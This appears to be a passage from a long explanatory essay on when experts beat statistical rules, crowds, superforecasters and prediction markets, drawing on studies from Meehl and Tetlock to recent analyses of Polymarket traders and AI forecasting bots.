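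Most of the professionals in the first column judge things, often the same kind of thing repeatedly, and can check their answers. Most of those in the second column judge or predict human behaviour. Livestock judges are in the first column, which makes it more plausible that butchers and farmers helped Galton's crowd guess the ox's weight accurately.

A place in the second column doesn't mean the public would do as well. A court judge may be poor at predicting who will reoffend but still know far more law than a juror. The mixed professions show why it is better to ask about tasks than about job titles. Auditors, for example, are better at checking accounts receivable than at spotting signs of fraud. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) likewise found that accuracy in weather forecasting differed much more between tasks than between forecasters.

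### Experts against simple rules

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as success at university and violent behaviour. Such a rule takes a few facts about a person, gives each a fixed weight and adds them up. The rules used only some of the information that the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

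Later reviews found a smaller advantage. Kahneman and Klein report that in 2000 William Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons of rules with professionals, mostly from psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63, the professionals in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Meehl, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, stressed that at most 5% of these studies favoured the clinician. The figure is nearer 6%, and his summary leaves out the many ties. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites another review, which also covered finance and forensics and found that the rules' average advantage was only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

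Part of this advantage comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the eleven scores and turned these weights into a rule. On new patients, each clinician's rule was almost always more accurate than the clinician, although Goldberg had derived the rules entirely from the clinicians' own judgements.

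The rule is more accurate because people who see the same case twice often judge it differently. Suppose a clinician's rule, applied the same way every time, typically misses by 10 points. If tiredness, mood and distraction move her actual judgements by a further 6 points at random, she typically misses by √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7. She may notice things the rule leaves out, but they would have to cut the 10-point error to 8 just to make up for her inconsistency, because √(8² + 6²) = 10.

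Experts' insight sometimes improves their accuracy more than their inconsistency reduces it. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* lists studies that repeated Goldberg's exercise with other judges. Replacing nine nuclear medicine physicians with models of themselves improved estimates of heart disease. But accuracy fell when researchers did the same with forty general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and with ten clinicians guessing people's IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests.

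Doctors also compare better with statistical rules in diagnosis than Meehl's studies might suggest. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules were rarely superior to a doctor's judgement. Usually one method missed fewer cases of disease but raised more false alarms. A doctor examining a patient can follow up an odd symptom even if it isn't among the recorded facts that a rule uses.

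Kahneman and Klein conclude that rules help most where the cues are weak, because statistical analysis can detect weak cues and a rule then uses them every time. Rules also help in very predictable tasks, such as running an airport train, where people's attention lapses. But they require a reliable measure of the outcome, plenty of similar past cases, and conditions that don't change too much. Personal lending meets these requirements, and rules have largely replaced loan officers there.

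None of these studies tested a lay group, but their findings are still relevant to one. Where a rule matches an experienced professional, a clerk who can add up can do as well by applying it. The clerk needs the rule, though, and it usually takes people who know the field to decide which facts belong in it.

### When doctors pool their diagnoses

Most studies of crowds in medicine combine the judgements of trained people. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues combined radiologists' separate readings of mammograms. The groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists, and they outperformed even the best radiologist.

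Ralf Kurvers and colleagues examined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, they found that a group of doctors beat its best member only when its members were similarly accurate. This was true whether the group took a majority vote or followed its most confident member.

When three doctors decide by majority vote, two much weaker colleagues overrule the best doctor more often when she is right than when she is wrong, as with Shapley and Grofman's three unequal voters. If she is right 85% of the time and all three err independently, two colleagues who are each right 80% of the time raise the group's accuracy to about 91%, but two who are each right only 65% of the time lower it to about 81%. The group matches her accuracy when each colleague is right about 70% of the time.

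A hospital can use this only if it knows how accurate its doctors are. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in images of the spine and recommends combining opinions when the doctors' accuracy is unknown. Seniority is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) used diagnoses from 290 general practitioners to simulate groups of three to nine. Choosing the most common diagnosis was much more accurate than relying on an average doctor, while following the most senior one lowered accuracy.

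Groups of less specialised doctors can also match individual specialists. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, groups of eight non-experts were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% for single experts and 58.6% for single non-experts. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used online cases that doctors and medical students had solved. Groups of nine reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for individuals, according to MDedge, and groups of non-specialists did better than individual specialists.

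The "non-experts" had medical training, and each already knew something about the disease, so these results don't show that the public can outdo experts. If laypeople can't see any difference between a harmless mole and a melanoma, combining their votes won't help. A fairer reading is that a specialist working alone loses part of her advantage, and that a panel of specialists would usually regain it.

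It may help to add a judge who makes different mistakes. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the decisions of one person and an AI system, and called in a second person only when they disagreed. Across six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The gain is greatest when the person and the AI system are similarly accurate and their errors are not closely correlated.

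### Can the public check the news?

Judging news is different because most people bring some relevant knowledge to it. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to half an hour. In addition, 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after seeing only the headline and opening lines, spending about 36 seconds on each article.

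The professionals often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) 49% of the time, only two agreed 42% of the time, and all three differed 9% of the time. On a finer scale of accuracy, the correlation between their ratings averaged 0.62.

The researchers then averaged the ratings of groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and compared them with the average of the three fact-checkers. When people could see who had published the article, the average of a group of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below the fact-checkers' correlation with one another, 0.62. With 22 people, the group's correlation rose to 0.66. When people couldn't see the publisher's name, it took a group of twelve to get close to 0.62.

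Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match the professionals, but their comparison favours the crowd. The average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with one another, her ratings would correlate with their average at about 0.72, which is slightly better than 22 laypeople do. The laypeople's result is still impressive for half a minute's work each, and ten ratings cost only about 90 cents per article.

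The crowd did best on clear cases. A group of 26 people compared an article that most of the fact-checkers had called true with one that they hadn't, and rated the true one higher 86% of the time. This rose to at least 90% on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and fell below 80% on the rest. Individuals were often wrong, but partisan errors could cancel out because the group had equal numbers from both parties. Allen and colleagues warn that this might fail where a majority shares a false belief about a minority.

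Their study can't show whether the crowd was ever right when the fact-checkers were wrong, because it treats the fact-checkers' verdict as the correct answer. Professionals don't always disagree so much. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact agreed almost completely on whether statements by Donald Trump were true. But it compared statements that both organisations had chosen to check, and these may have been easier to judge.

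Laypeople might not do any better if they researched each story, since *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found that searching online can make people more likely to believe false articles. Part of a fact-checker's training is learning which search results to ignore.

Social media companies now let users write corrections as well as rate articles. Twitter, now X, began this with Birdwatch, since renamed Community Notes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. Allen and colleagues' results don't transfer directly to these schemes, because their study assigned articles to people at random. Birdwatch users could choose what to rate, which makes it easier for an organised group to swing the result. X tries to prevent this by publishing a note only when users who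 usually disagree both find it helpful. That stops one side from outvoting the other, but it means that a correct note stays hidden if one side rejects it. Users can also cite professional fact-checks in their notes, so the notes don't put the public in competition with professionals.

### Sorting the tasks

Experts have the clearest advantage where they get good feedback, the skill takes years to learn, and laypeople have little relevant information to combine. The table applies these conditions to some of the tasks above. The verdicts on fires and obscure news stories are inferences, since nobody in these studies tested a lay group on those tasks.

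| Task | Feedback | Training needed | Do laypeople hold relevant information? | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Quick and clear | Years | Very little | The expert |
| Judging whether a burning building will collapse | Quick and clear | Years | Very little | The experienced commander |
| Reading a mammogram | Slow, but tests can settle it | Years | Almost none | Several similarly accurate doctors |
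| Predicting who will leave a job | Slow and patchy | Little, once somebody has built a rule | Some | A statistical rule |
| Picking shares | Quick, but mostly luck | Training helps little | Yes, but the price already reflects it | Nobody reliably |
| Guessing the weight of an ox | Clear | Some | Yes | A large mixed crowd, or a few good butchers |
| Judging whether a headline is plausible | Rare | Some | Yes | Close: a balanced crowd nearly matches one fact-checker |
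| Investigating an obscure news story | Rare | A good deal | Little | The fact-checkers |
| Judging whether a dinner pleases the guests | Immediate | None | Yes, all of it | The guests |

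## Who has forecast the future better, experts or the public?

People who forecast politics rarely get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs. A commentator who predicts that a regime will collapse within ten years may wait a decade to be proved wrong, and can then say that it nearly collapsed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock therefore spent about two decades collecting forecasts precise enough to score, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

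His 284 experts commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and together made more than 80,000 forecasts. Most questions, such as whether a country's debt would rise, fall or stay about the same, had three possible answers, and the experts gave each a probability. According to the Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, specialists on a region hardly did better than chance, and no better than experts on other subjects who followed the region only in the news. They clearly beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing. But simple rules, such as assuming that the latest trend would continue, did at least as well as the experts, and statistical models did much better.

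The people Tetlock called "dilettantes" were forecasting outside their own subject, but they also had doctorates, as the consultancy Arb Research pointed out in a comment added to its review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022). A specialist on Brazil could forecast Polish politics about as well as a specialist on Poland, and both did far better than the students. People often retell this as amateurs matching experts, partly because of the word "dilettantes", and Arb Research once remembered it that way too.

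The experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than what they had studied. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. A hedgehog who believes economic growth brings democracy applies this idea to every country, while a fox weighs it against factors such as the army's loyalty and the price of oil. The foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

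### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament between five teams from universities and industry. One team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, written by members of this team, explains that they wanted to see whether training and teamwork could improve people's forecasts. The project recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions with a deadline and a clear outcome, such as whether a country would enter a recession within a year.

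According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the project trained people to think in probabilities and avoid common biases, and combined everybody's forecasts with an algorithm. Each year it also named the top 2% superforecasters and had them work together in teams. Of these methods, selecting the best people helped most.

With thousands of entrants, some will forecast very well by luck, but their accuracy should fall back towards the average the following year. The superforecasters became more accurate instead, which suggests that their success was at least partly due to skill. However, they had also gained better teammates, which may explain some of the improvement.

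The algorithm gave more weight to people with a good record, and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The push makes sense if forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each has separate evidence that raises her estimate to 70%. Each piece of evidence favours the event by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 49 to 9, which is a probability of about 84%. The average of the two estimates is only 70%. But if both estimates came from reading the same article, 70% would be right and the push would make the forecast overconfident.

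The project won easily. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say it was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other four teams. Choosing good forecasters still matters when their forecasts are combined. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives combined scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters. Lower scores are better, so the superforecasters' score was 25% better.

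### Did they beat the intelligence agencies?

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret information. People usually trace this claim to a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues. But the study used 139 questions that ran until early summer 2014, and fewer than a fifth of them had closed when Ignatius wrote. Nobody outside seems to know exactly which figures he had seen.

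Goldstein's study compared the project's best algorithm with a prediction market where analysts bet on events. The algorithm drew on thousands of regular volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, so the study did not directly compare superforecasters with analysts. The project's Brier score was about 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the analysts' score of about 0.23.

Arb's review examines how much of this gap came from the people and how much from the algorithm. The project also ran a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market, while the plain average of its volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. So whether much the same volunteers beat the analysts depended on how the researchers combined their forecasts. Nobody put the analysts' forecasts through the project's algorithm, so we can't know exactly how much of the gap would have remained, but technicalities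 and Yagudin are probably right that it would have shrunk.

Readers of the review suggested other explanations. Tim Oliver noted that the project rewarded its volunteers with $150 gift cards, and that the analysts may have trusted information too much because it was secret. Christian Ruhl added that the analysts were not always experts on the questions they bet on, since an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

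Good Judgment argues indirectly that the people mattered too. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the algorithm's. If the algorithm beat the analysts' market, then the superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts too. This inference is reasonable, but it combines results from different years and questions.

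A fair test would combine both groups' forecasts in the same way. Arb found only one study that did this. It was unpublished, and its forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts. In the study Arb considered best, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

The written reports that intelligence agencies normally produce are even harder to judge. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner concluded that the analysts' prediction market had been more accurate than such reports. They had five analysts estimate the probabilities that the reports implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion. The reports' average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on who had read them, and readers who were better forecasters themselves inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. The agencies could have resolved the dispute by scoring their own forecasts,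 but Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, say that US agencies do not do this systematically.

### Social scientists and the public

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers chose to take part and practised a lot, so they were not typical members of the public. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) compared 86 teams of social scientists with 802 Americans recruited online. Both groups received 39 months of past figures on topics such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, then forecast the monthly figures for the year from May 2020.

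Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public. They did better on four of the twelve measures: life satisfaction, polarisation, and two kinds of bias about gender and careers. The evidence of a difference was substantial only for life satisfaction.

The researchers also compared the scientists with three simple methods, which used the historical average, random changes like those in the past, or a straight line through past data. The scientists beat all three on only one measure. In a second tournament six months later, 120 teams with newer data beat all three on five measures, but their forecasts of polarisation were clearly less accurate than the straight line.

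The first year of a pandemic was an unusually hard time to forecast. The researchers' main test also compares the errors of individual laypeople with those of the scientists' teams, although they describe the public's forecasts as the wisdom of the crowd. Averaging the laypeople's forecasts before scoring them would probably have improved the public's score, though averaging the teams' forecasts would have helped the scientists too.

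Experts had an advantage in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016). Nearly 10,000 online workers performed a simple task under 18 conditions, such as different rates of pay or comparisons with other people. The researchers told 208 academics the results for three conditions and asked them to predict how hard people would work under the other fifteen. Students and 762 online workers also made predictions.

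In DellaVigna and Pope's study, a typical academic's predictions missed by 8% of the average score. Undergraduates did somewhat worse, MBA students did significantly worse, and online workers did much worse. But the non-experts did as well as the academics at putting the study's fifteen conditions in the right order. In each group, a typical individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. The online workers' combined forecast had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics'.

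The two results are compatible because the online workers often misjudged the general level of effort. Suppose three bonus schemes would lead people to produce 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100 items. An economist guesses 1,950, 1,900 and 2,100, so she is out by 50 on average but puts the first two in the wrong order. An online worker guesses 1,400, 1,500 and 1,600, so he is out by 500 each time but gets the order right. The worker's guesses are more useful to a manager who only wants to rank the schemes, but the economist's are better for judging whether a scheme will pay for itself.

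The missing sense of scale may also help explain why the public did relatively well in the Forecasting Collaborative's tournament, where everybody could see more than three years of past figures for what they had to predict.

Combining the 208 academics' forecasts reduced the error from 8% to 5%, which was better than 96% of the academics did individually. The formula for correlated errors implies a correlation of roughly 0.39 between their errors, so the average of five academics should miss by about 5.7%. A minister who consults five economists therefore gets about three-quarters of the benefit of consulting 208. Their eminence does not seem to matter much. Full professors and frequently cited academics were, if anything, slightly less accurate than their colleagues, although the academics had expected the opposite.

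### Three groups in one tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is the most direct comparison of specialists, superforecasters and the public. Its 169 participants forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence, first alone and then in teams.

The Forecasting Research Institute has published conflicting group sizes. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a post the institute wrote with Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The post's figures must be right, because it also records that 89 superforecasters completed the first survey.

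The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

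The public lost by a wide margin, but ability may not explain all of it. The participants spent months on the tournament and could discuss their forecasts with one another, so some of their advantage may have come from effort. The experts were also a varied group. Of the 14 experts on biological risks, eight were graduate students and only one was a professor. More senior specialists might have done better, though how professors did in DellaVigna and Pope's study gives little reason to expect it.

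The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. If taking the median improved the public's accuracy as much, the public's median forecast would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical participant's. This estimate is rough, because the public's errors might cancel out more, or less, than the participants' did.

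Individual participants did not beat two simple methods: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The group's median may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat continuing the trend. These methods did well because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. In 2022 Arb was 95% confident that skilled forecasters beat simple models, but this seems to depend on the questions.

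### When specialists see further

Arb also thought that specialists might have more of an advantage in a complex field such as machine learning. The tournament's questions about AI support this, but its questions about climate technology do not:

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | Higher than expected | 9.3% chance | 21.4% chance |
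| AI's score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | Higher than expected | 7.2% chance | 25% chance |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | Higher than expected | 20.1% chance | 43.5% chance |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI achieved it in July 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
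| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

On average, the specialists gave the four AI results a 24.6% chance, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. The specialists were less wrong, but neither group expected the results. The four questions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because fast progress in AI pushed all four results in the same direction.

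The superforecasters were more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. In all six cases the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made the specialists more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. It is therefore hard to tell whether the AI specialists knew something the superforecasters did not, or were simply more optimistic about their own field, as the climate specialists seem to have been.

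*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public each month about the future of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from this panel and elsewhere with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

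Specialists have now twice done better at forecasting AI, though again most of the questions depended on a single trend. In a period of rapid progress, anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look like a good forecaster. Company leaders may also know about products before anyone else, and they have a commercial reason to sound optimistic. The enthusiasts were not right about everything, since Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

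AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary tournament questions. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) created *ForecastBench*, a test that puts the same questions to people and AI systems. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone. Newer human forecasts give a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals from the forecasting website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance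 and down from about 20 points a year earlier. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the bots' main advantage is that they can do a week's research in half an hour. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to find out how well the bots do on less ordinary questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

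### Knowledge, skill and numbers

Becoming well informed about a subject seems to improve forecasts more than going on to specialize in it. Tetlock's students and the educated public in the 2022 tournament forecast much less accurately than specialists, but specialists had little or no advantage over well-informed outsiders. This may be because outsiders can look up most of what matters for a question about next year. Fast-moving technical fields may be an exception, since specialists hear about new results first and can better judge which are important.

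Superforecasters can make up for knowing less about a subject by checking how often similar things have happened, starting from the current trend, and revising their estimates when they learn something new. Specialists can use these methods too. In the Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, the scientists who did better tended to have expertise in the subject, use simpler models, and base their forecasts on past data. A government could therefore train its specialists to forecast, or use specialists and superforecasters together, as Warren Hatch of Good Judgment suggested in reply to Arb.

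Combining forecasts helped in nearly every study that tried it, but the median forecasts of specialists and superforecasters for the price of hydrogen were both too low, so any mixture of the two would have been too low as well. Even a large group of specialists can share a large error. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though the result still awaits formal validation.

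Most of this evidence is about questions with clear answers within a few years, but governments also need to consider risks over many decades, where the groups disagree far more. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance that a disease would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.012%. The median for the seven biological risk specialists who answered was 1.01%, about 84 times as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

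Past accuracy does not help decide between them either, because people who did well on the 38 short-term questions were no more likely to take one side than the other. A compromise between the two groups' figures depends on how they are averaged. The ordinary average is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, is about 0.1%.

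## Does a crowd's accuracy come from a few of its members?

The Good Judgment Project's algorithm gave more weight to forecasters with good records, but somebody had to keep the records and set the weights. A prediction market, where people bet on events by trading contracts, does something similar with money. On Polymarket, one of the two largest, a Yes contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose Yes costs 60 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so she buys Yes and pushes its price up. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain as much by buying No for 40 cents, which pushes the price of Yes down. When the two sides balance, people read the price of Yes as the event's probability.

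People with more money move the price further. Suppose ten well-informed people with $200 each put the chance of an event at 80%, while ninety others with $10 each put it at 40%. The plain average of their beliefs is 44%. But if they all stake the share of their money that would make it grow fastest in the long run (gamblers call this the Kelly rule), the price settles at the average weighted by money:

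(2,000 × 0.8 + 900 × 0.4)/2,900 ≈ 0.68

If the event happens, the ten's share of the money rises from 69% to 82%, so they will have more influence in the next market. If it doesn't, their share falls to 43%. Profits and losses therefore work a little like Shapley and Grofman's weights, except that nobody has to know beforehand who is accurate. The economist Siemroth adds that people with more to bet also have more reason to do research.

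This may explain why an unrepresentative set of traders can still produce good prices. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that 86% of traders in the 2024 US election markets on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, were male and half were under 30, but their politics did not bias the prices. On PredictIt in 2016, where nobody could put more than $850 into a contract, people's bets followed their party more closely. Because of the limit, traders who only wanted to make money may have been unable to correct the price.

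However, a prediction market's price is only roughly a probability. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) recounts an objection by the economist Charles Manski. If traders have equal budgets and bet everything on whichever side looks profitable, a price of 60 cents means that 60% of them put the chance above 60%. Their average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%. Long waits also lower prices. Someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay almost 60 cents for a 60% chance of $1 in ten days, but only about 49 cents if the payout is five years away.

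### Calibration and information

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026) checked forecasts on about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that the forecasts were well calibrated overall. But the researchers found consistent overestimates or underestimates in some highly consequential areas.

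Good calibration overall can hide such biases. Suppose a market gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred possible wars, of which 20 break out, and to each of a hundred possible election upsets, of which 40 happen. Its 30% forecasts look perfect when pooled, but a government that relied on the war forecasts would overestimate the risk of war. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and pointed out that a bias can survive if few informed traders bet against it.

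The economics blogger Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is the wrong test. In a sport without draws, half of all teams win, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone pick a winner. A market that gave one team in each match a 100% chance and was wrong 1% of the time would be slightly less well calibrated but far more useful.

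He prefers the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty measures how hard the questions are. His two imaginary markets score as follows:

| Market | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
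| Gives every team 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Names every winner, wrong 1% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Despite Decker's objection, markets in his own comparison consistently beat every other kind of forecast he tried except bookmakers' odds on sport, which also come from betting.

### Separating skill from luck

If prediction markets are informative, the information might come from the whole crowd or from a few of its members. Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026) studied this using every trade on Polymarket from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion.

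Among so many gamblers, some will get rich by luck, so the researchers could not simply pick out the biggest winners. Nechepurenko (2026) describes their method in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. For each account, the researchers kept the events, prices, amounts and times of its trades but had a computer choose at random whether the account had bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times and called the account skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

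Suppose a trader makes equal bets at 50 cents on ten unrelated events. Someone who chose sides by tossing a coin would win nine or more of them only about 1% of the time, so a trader who wins nine counts as skilled. A trader who wins seven counts as lucky, because a coin-tosser would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The researchers used one coin flip for all of an account's trades on the same event, because ten linked bets on one election are effectively one bet.

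| Group | Share of accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% | Over 30% of all gains, together with market makers |
| Market makers, who offer to trade with both sides | 0.1% | Included above |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | About 69% of all gains |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | Losses |
| Unskilled losers, who did worse than chance | 6.4% | Losses |

Most of the winnings went to people who may only have been lucky. According to The Jerusalem Post, just 12% of the biggest winners passed a test for skill, and about 60% of the lucky winners lost money betting on a separate set of events.

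The 3% figure is weak evidence of skill by itself, because a test with a 5% threshold passes about 5% of people with no skill. The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on another, compared with roughly 10% for mutual fund managers. If all of them had passed the first time by luck, only about 5% should have passed again. A repeat rate of 44% means that at least 41% of the first group must have been skilled, even if every skilled trader passed again. However, the researchers divided the events at random rather than into earlier and later ones, so the repeat rate does not show how long an advantage lasts.

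The skilled accounts' trades also predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. IAQF's *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), a seminar announcement for the study, says these traders react to public news as it arrives, bet against the crowd's mistakes and remove contradictions between prices. For example, if Yes contracts on two rival candidates cost 55 and 50 cents, at least one is too expensive, because only one candidate can win.

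### Could the market do without the other 97%?

Gómez-Cram and colleagues conclude that Polymarket's accuracy comes from an informed minority, not the crowd. But that minority is 54,477 accounts, roughly the number of people who voted on moves against Kasparov. Some people may have several accounts, and few of these skilled traders will trade in any one market. Even so, the minority is much closer to a large select crowd (a subset of a crowd chosen for past accuracy) than to a panel of five experts, and nobody appointed its members.

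The minority may also take part only because the majority does. A good forecaster can only profit if somebody takes the other side of her bets. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* explains that uninformed traders can push prices away from the truth, but that without them people have less to gain from collecting information and so collect less of it. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a similar subsidy on Kalshi. People bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No, and their losses help to cover what market makers lose to informed traders. A market open only to the skilled 3% might therefore be less accurate than the current one, because its traders could only win money from one another.

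Adding uninformed money to a market does not automatically make its prices more accurate. People who win a bet on Polymarket tend to spend the winnings in other markets they already use, and Decker used these windfalls to estimate the effect of extra money. In the short run, it changed neither prices nor accuracy. He thinks the prospect of a bigger market could still encourage people to build better forecasts, an effect his test would miss. His result is consistent with a market in which skilled traders quickly correct everyone else, but hard to reconcile with the idea that a price is simply an average that improves as more people join.

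Traders can profit without forecasting well. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises Joshua Della Vedova's study of 222 million trades, in which ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders did no better than chance but made $133 million because they got better prices. Gómez-Cram and colleagues' test would also count this as skill, because someone who keeps paying 48 cents for contracts worth 50 cents makes money, and would lose money if the trades were reversed. Some of the accounts they classed as skilled may therefore have profited from good prices rather than good forecasts.

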